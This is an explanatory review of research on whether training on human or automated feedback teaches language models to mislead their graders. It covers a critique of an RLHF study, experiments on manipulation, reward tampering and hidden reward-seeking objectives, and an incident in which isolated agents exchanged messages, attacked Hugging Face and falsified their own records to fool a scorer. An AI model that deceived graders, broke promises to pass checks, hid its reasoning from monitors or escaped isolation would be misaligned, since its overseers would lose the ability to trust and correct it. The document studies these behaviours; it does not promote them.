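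They began by rerunning the training for the reading questions with the general reward and got the original pattern: the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But their trained policies each gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the fine-tuned model that Wen and colleagues had released, which had not yet been through RLHF, chose B on 88.5% of questions. Wen and colleagues had not known about this.

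Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to the inputs. The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They had GPT-4o assess the shortened stories, and it rated 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set as lacking enough information to determine the answer. During PPO, the reward models received only the question, the options, and the policy's answer and argument, not the story. The task-specific reward model had also been trained without the stories. The policy therefore usually lacked the information to determine the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could reward little more than a plausible argument.

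In the original paper, however, correctness improved in the control run on the reading questions, so if that run used the same shortened stories, the policy could still learn something about which answers were right.

The critics then reran the general-reward setting with three changes. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can take much longer inputs, and rewrote the prompts. The new prompts instructed the policy to reason before answering and showed the reward model which quotations came from the story. The reward hacking disappeared, and accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas the original policy had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing.

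In another run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story clearly made a large difference. But the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, which must also have depended on the older model, the original prompts or both. They acknowledge that they did not separate these two factors. Yet in their summary they attribute the reward hacking "entirely" to the missing and shortened stories, which is inconsistent with the result of this run.

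For this comparison, the critics also used a narrow definition of reward hacking, counting a run only if the proxy reward rose and accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues' hypothesis requires only that approval rise much more than correctness. A policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance may still be getting better at defending wrong answers. Even the policy that reached 70% accuracy might have become more convincing on the other 30%. Nobody knows whether either happened, because the critics did not repeat the human study.

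They reran only one of the three settings, partly because each run took eight high-end GPUs about three days. For programming, they mainly inspected the code and data. The code cut off roughly 30–35% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest this could have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs, but they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the programming result.

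### The reply

In a reply included in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, Wen and colleagues defended the flawed supervision as part of the design. They said that they had not prompted the policy to deceive, trained it on deceptive examples or explicitly rewarded deception, and that a reward a model can exploit does not make the resulting deception of humans intentional. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model, they said, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also argued that shortening inputs is common in popular training software and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They added that intentionality is a spectrum and that people can reasonably disagree about where to draw the line.

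The point about limited time has some merit, since real raters do skip the source material. But a rater with three minutes can look up a quotation, as the evaluators in this study could, while a reward model without the story cannot. Wen and colleagues cited earlier experiments in which the judges also lacked the full text. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help, such as a tool that verified quotations and, in some versions, a debate between two models. The defence of shortened inputs is weaker because, although some companies may well train this way, a policy that is not given the evidence is not choosing persuasion over truth.

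The reply also describes the work as a "model organism", meaning a model that researchers build with a particular flaw so they can study it. A commenter on LessWrong objected that neither they nor the researchers citing the paper had understood it that way. The objection is fair, because the paper repeatedly presents its setup as standard and innocuous.

However, Chandna and colleagues go too far when they write that the paper never mentions these features. A table of training data in its appendix lists the task-specific reward model's inputs as the question, the options, and the answer with its argument, so an attentive reader could have noticed that the story was missing. This disclosure was poor, because the table also omits the story from the policy's inputs, even though the policy received part of it. A reader could easily assume that the researchers had left the story out of the table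 for brevity. The paper does not disclose at all that the code shortened the stories.

### What survives in each setting

Later work has weakened the reading result with the general reward the most. People accepted more wrong answers after training, and nothing in the critique casts doubt on that. But the policy learned to persuade in a setting where it mostly could not learn to answer correctly, and the one attempt to repeat the training with a newer model and full information ended with much higher accuracy. The result is now weak evidence of how often well-run RLHF leads people to accept more wrong answers.

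Nobody has rerun the reading task with the task-specific reward. The original result deserves about the same skepticism, because the policy was given the same shortened stories and the reward model had even less opportunity to learn what a correct answer looks like.

The programming result is the most reliable because most problem descriptions were complete, a correct program always earned the full reward, and the proxy matched human verdicts about as well as another person would. It is moderate evidence that training against simple checks produces faulty work that gets past people who rely on simple checks. It is less direct evidence about RLHF as companies practise it, because the reward came from a hand-written rule rather than a model of human preferences.

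The critics do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say misleading behaviour has already appeared in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a separate experiment that also points to such an incentive. In it, RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On the Marketplace test set, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with statements that are literally true.

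### Persuasion without knowledge of the grader

Taken at face value, Wen and colleagues' original result would support the first two of Cotra's five claims, which concern evaluators' errors and training that picks up those errors. The human study adds evidence that sycophancy scores could not provide, because its evaluators were trying to be accurate and had no opinion of their own for the policy to flatter.

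It would not support claim 3, that the model knows it is departing from what its developers want. Wen and colleagues counted an output as misleading if it was wrong and a person believed it. They did not test what the policy represented about its evaluators or developers, and nothing in the results suggests that these small models had situational awareness. The critics' reruns are evidence against claim 3, at least for the reading task, because a policy that answers B to nearly every question is not working out the truth and then concealing it. In Cotra's example of the medieval Church, by contrast, Alex knows the truth before it misleads anyone.

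Claim 4 is no better supported. The policy succeeded with evaluators whose verdicts were not used in its training, but Wen and colleagues' own hypothesis explains this without a general strategy for winning approval. A habit that exploits the proxy's weaknesses will also work on people who share them. Each policy was also tested only on the kind of task it was trained on, where a learned habit and a reward-seeking strategy would look the same.

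The control run is the only part of the study that bears on claim 5, and it counts slightly against the claim. Replacing the flawed reward with an accurate one greatly reduced the misleading effect. This would probably not reassure Cotra, because her argument concerns tasks for which nobody can supply an accurate reward.

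## Tests of whether models knowingly aim at their graders (2024–2026)

A model can flatter users and mislead evaluators without wanting reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning gives no general reason to expect a model to want reward. Turner described reward as shaping a network from outside, because the training algorithm uses it to strengthen whatever computation led to a good output. A model rewarded for correct sums may get better at sums without ever caring about the reward.

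Turner reserved the term "reward optimizer" for a system that gets a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A later note limits the essay's argument to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly from the rewards it receives. PPO, which Wen and colleagues used, is one such method, so the argument applies to RLHF.

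Cotra put the burden of proof on anyone who expects a capable model to keep passing up reward it could get by deceiving its graders. Saying that the model has other habits only begins to meet that burden, since training would keep pushing against any habit that reduced its reward. Her argument doesn't need reward to be a model's goal by definition.

Turner has since conceded that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward that a language model already has. The 2022 essay assumed that a network would form its goals before it knew what reward was, but language models read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner still predicts that ordinary training won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. In Turner's view, most reported reward hacking involves finding unintended solutions to a task, which doesn't require a desire for reward, and when a model writes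 about getting "higher reward", the phrase may just mean doing well.

### Manipulating only susceptible users

Users, unlike paid annotators, rate their own conversations, so a model can influence their feelings before they give a rating. Developers have become interested in training directly on these ratings, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o rollback.

Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users in settings that resembled everyday use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 random conversations would have about a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Further safety training and using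 other models as judges helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes making the manipulation subtler.

This is better evidence for claim 3 than flattery is, because the models' behaviour depended on who was rating them. But training rewarded manipulation only when certain cues were present, so a model could have learned to respond to those cues without knowing that its developers would object. The users were also simulated, with weaknesses the researchers had chosen.

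### From flattery to tampering

Denison and colleagues, in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), asked whether minor gaming leads to worse gaming. They trained models on a series of tasks with exploitable rewards, beginning with flattering a user's political views and moving on to falsely recording work as completed. They then put the models in a new situation where the models could interfere with the calculation of their own reward.

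The models tampered in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model that had not been through the training series never did so in 100,000 trials. Training the flattery away afterwards made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

Turner reads the low rate as support for the 2022 essay, since the models nearly always left an obviously exploitable reward alone. Turner seems right about what models usually do. But the models sometimes tampered with their reward without having been trained to, and a narrow habit of flattery wouldn't produce that behavior. The result is modest evidence that gaming can spread across tasks, as claim 4 requires, when researchers design the curriculum to encourage it.

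In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable partly prevented this. The reward came from automatic tests, so the result provides little evidence about training on human approval.

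### A model built to please its reward model

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a model to be a reward-seeker. They trained it on invented documents about systematic errors in the reward models used for RLHF, then rewarded it for exploiting some of those errors. The model also exploited other errors that were described in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting.

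A learned habit can't easily explain that last step, because training had never reinforced those particular outputs. The model had to use its belief about what reward models score highly to decide what to write. Four teams audited the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three uncovered the objective. The experiment shows that a language model can have the disposition Cotra described, but because the researchers deliberately instilled it, the experiment can't be used to estimate how often ordinary RLHF would produce it.

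### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to a model that nobody had built to seek reward. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research, used four intermediate versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, all from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

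They changed each version's beliefs about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. To do this, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals that treated the grader's preference as fact. Stating the preference in a prompt might not have worked, because a capable model could disbelieve it or recognise a test. The documents described what graders reward but never showed a model acting on it, so the model had no examples to imitate.

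In preliminary trials, models that learned one authority's taste tended to assume that other authorities shared it. A model might then adopt the grader's favourite coding style in order to serve the user. To rule this out, the researchers set the authorities against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers some feature f and the developer prefers its opposite, and a second copy learned the reverse. They then compared how often the two copies produced f:

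gap = R(grader wants f, developer wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, developer wants f)

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. A fixed habit, such as always using single quotation marks in code, raises both rates equally, so it doesn't change the gap.

The researchers began with trivial coding-style choices. Averaged over 14 evaluations, late versions of o3 favoured the grader over the rival authority by a wider margin than early versions did, whether the rival was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so later versions had not just become more responsive to documents about authorities in general. The increase in the grader's margin was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

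They then tested the model's honesty by requiring it to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool. The model could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. It did so at the following rates.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
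| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version and about 68 in the late one. A second test, on falsifying records, showed the same pattern. A habit of finishing tasks no matter what can't explain the late result, because both copies started with the same habits. Deference to the company's leadership can't explain it either, because the late version mostly went against leadership's wishes in both conditions.

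This is the strongest evidence for claim 4 so far, and it also supports claim 3. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, worked out what the grader would probably pass, made the promise and broke it. In another, about quotation marks, it recalled only the grader's preference. The model knowingly disregarded what developers want in the first transcript, but may not have in the second. The researchers selected both transcripts as illustrations, so the transcripts can't show how common each kind of behavior is.

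The method passed a check on two models that Højmark and colleagues had not trained. Redwood Research, another safety group, had produced them, and both cheated on coding tests. When the models chose between two ways of writing lists in Python, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points in one, up from 33 in the original model, and 15 points in the other, up from 2. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the cheating had apparently come with a broader tendency to try to satisfy graders.

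The o3 results call for caution because they come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The documents about the grader might have been more convincing than those about leadership, though that wouldn't explain why the gap grew during training. The models completed their tasks and didn't tamper with the reward signal, so they don't meet Turner's strict definition of a reward optimizer. The grader in the documents was also an automatic code checker. Cotra's scenario includes such rewards, but a model may track what a program checks without tracking what a human rater will miss.

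### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

A model that approached every task by looking for a way to cheat would be nearly useless, so if late o3 is typical of what reinforcement learning produces, it is puzzling that people find such models useful. The blogger Nostalgebraist made this point about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026). The model cheated so often in tests by the evaluation group METR that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score, yet Nostalgebraist used it almost daily for programming and could hardly recall it cheating.

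Nostalgebraist distinguishes "flexible reward-pursuit", which adapts to whatever a grader seems to want, from "reward-instilled reflexes", which persist after they stop making sense. Claude Opus, for instance, tends to oversell its work. It readily agrees that a user dislikes this, then does it again. A model trying to satisfy the user, or even to satisfy a careless judge of the conversation, would stop.

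A co-author of the o3 experiments replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and that people regularly see them cheat in ordinary coding. Nostalgebraist already believed that models adapt in this way and disputed only how far the behavior extends beyond situations that resemble graded ones. Both explanations can therefore be right about the same model. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular kind of situation, and suggest that one model might please users by rule of thumb in conversation but reason about graders when it writes code.

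### Reasoning about graders

Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes discuss how their work will be scored. OpenAI tracked this during the same o3 training run, using the term "metagaming" for reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the task's scenario. Metagaming became more common in both capability and alignment tests. In one test, the model considered which survey answers would "maximize final reward". The trend also appeared on a task where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning doesn't explain it. The model also searched more often for an actual grader in its environment.

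Such passages show that a model has the concepts claim 3 requires, but they are weaker evidence of motive, because a model can reason about a grader while behaving well, behaving badly or misunderstanding the task. On one of the tests, the model reasoned more and more about reward and oversight, but its rate of misaligned actions showed no significant net change. Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training tasks.

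Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 describes tests for awareness of graders that the model doesn't write down. The tests used another version of the model, which differed from the final one in important ways. Researchers used a tool that turns internal activations into written descriptions, and checked the results with simpler probes because the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details. In some coding environments, the model often represented the fact that it would be graded, almost always without mentioning it. Usually this was a passive belief. Sometimes the model appeared to be choosing actions to suit the grader, nearly always in environments that Anthropic had classed as at high risk of exploitation. Both kinds of awareness grew during training.

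The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representation of being graded. The model flagged fewer minor decisions as judgement calls, drew less attention to its own good conduct and announced less often that it was following instructions. Its reward also fell. The effects were mostly superficial, and Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behaviour. Still, this may be the closest anyone has come to observing the kind of sycophancy Cotra meant, because the affected habits were ways of looking good and the graders were models judging the assistant's behaviour, which is closer to human approval than automatic tests are. But when researchers made the training prompts more like real use, these habits became rarer while awareness of the grader fell only modestly, so something else was also sustaining them.

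OpenAI warns that models could keep thinking about graders but stop writing those thoughts down, which would make written reasoning weaker evidence. In Anthropic's experiments, a monitor that read only the model's written reasoning already flagged far fewer episodes than the tool that read its activations. A transcript that never mentions a grader is therefore weak evidence that the model ignored it. Experiments that change a model's beliefs avoid part of this problem because they measure what the model does, but a model that noticed the implanted beliefs could still hide its preferences.

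### What further training removes

The o3 work also allows a rough test of claim 5, because OpenAI compared a late training version with the released model, which had been through alignment training. On an impossible coding task, reasoning about graders and oversight barely fell, from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. On a test in which the model could deliberately do badly to escape restrictions, such reasoning rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. On the record-falsification test, such reasoning fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

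The last result may be a success, but OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to act well for good reasons or to stop writing its calculations down. Cotra predicted this ambiguity in 2022. The other two results support the first half of claim 5 more firmly, because routine alignment training left the reasoning in place and made the behaviour worse on one test.

Some fixes do reduce sycophancy, as brief further training on synthetic examples did in Flan-PaLM. This counts against a strong form of claim 5, that sycophancy resists every fix. It is little evidence against Cotra's version, which is about models that understand their graders well enough to pass a test without changing their strategy. In a model without that understanding, reducing sycophancy may only replace one habit with another.

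### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden string by exploiting one specified weakness in a program, and many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did. Cotra conducted the investigation with a METR colleague and a researcher from Redwood.

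About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They attacked it largely to learn how an automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to work out the answer to any task, a hidden string, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a string obtained in the wrong way. Some also developed ways to falsify the record of their own actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this.

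No such check existed, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the string. For days, they acted on a false belief about the grader. The instructions had ruled out other methods of getting the string, and agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Both claim 3 and the motive in claim 4 look well supported for these agents in this setting.

However, agents repeatedly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Some risked little, because they thought they had already disqualified themselves. OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain some of the cooperation.

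METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident can't show that reward taught it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the attack and made errors that they sometimes caught late.

Cotra has since said that, compared with the reward hacks of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In August 2026 she thought frontier agents could probably establish a hidden, lasting foothold inside an AI company within six months, and that this could plausibly lead to a takeover as the company handed more work to its models. She acknowledged that the agents in the incident had made little effort to hide from people, but thought they could easily have done so if they had focused on human investigators.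 In every case METR examined, the agents' stated reason for falsifying records was to fool the automated scorer.
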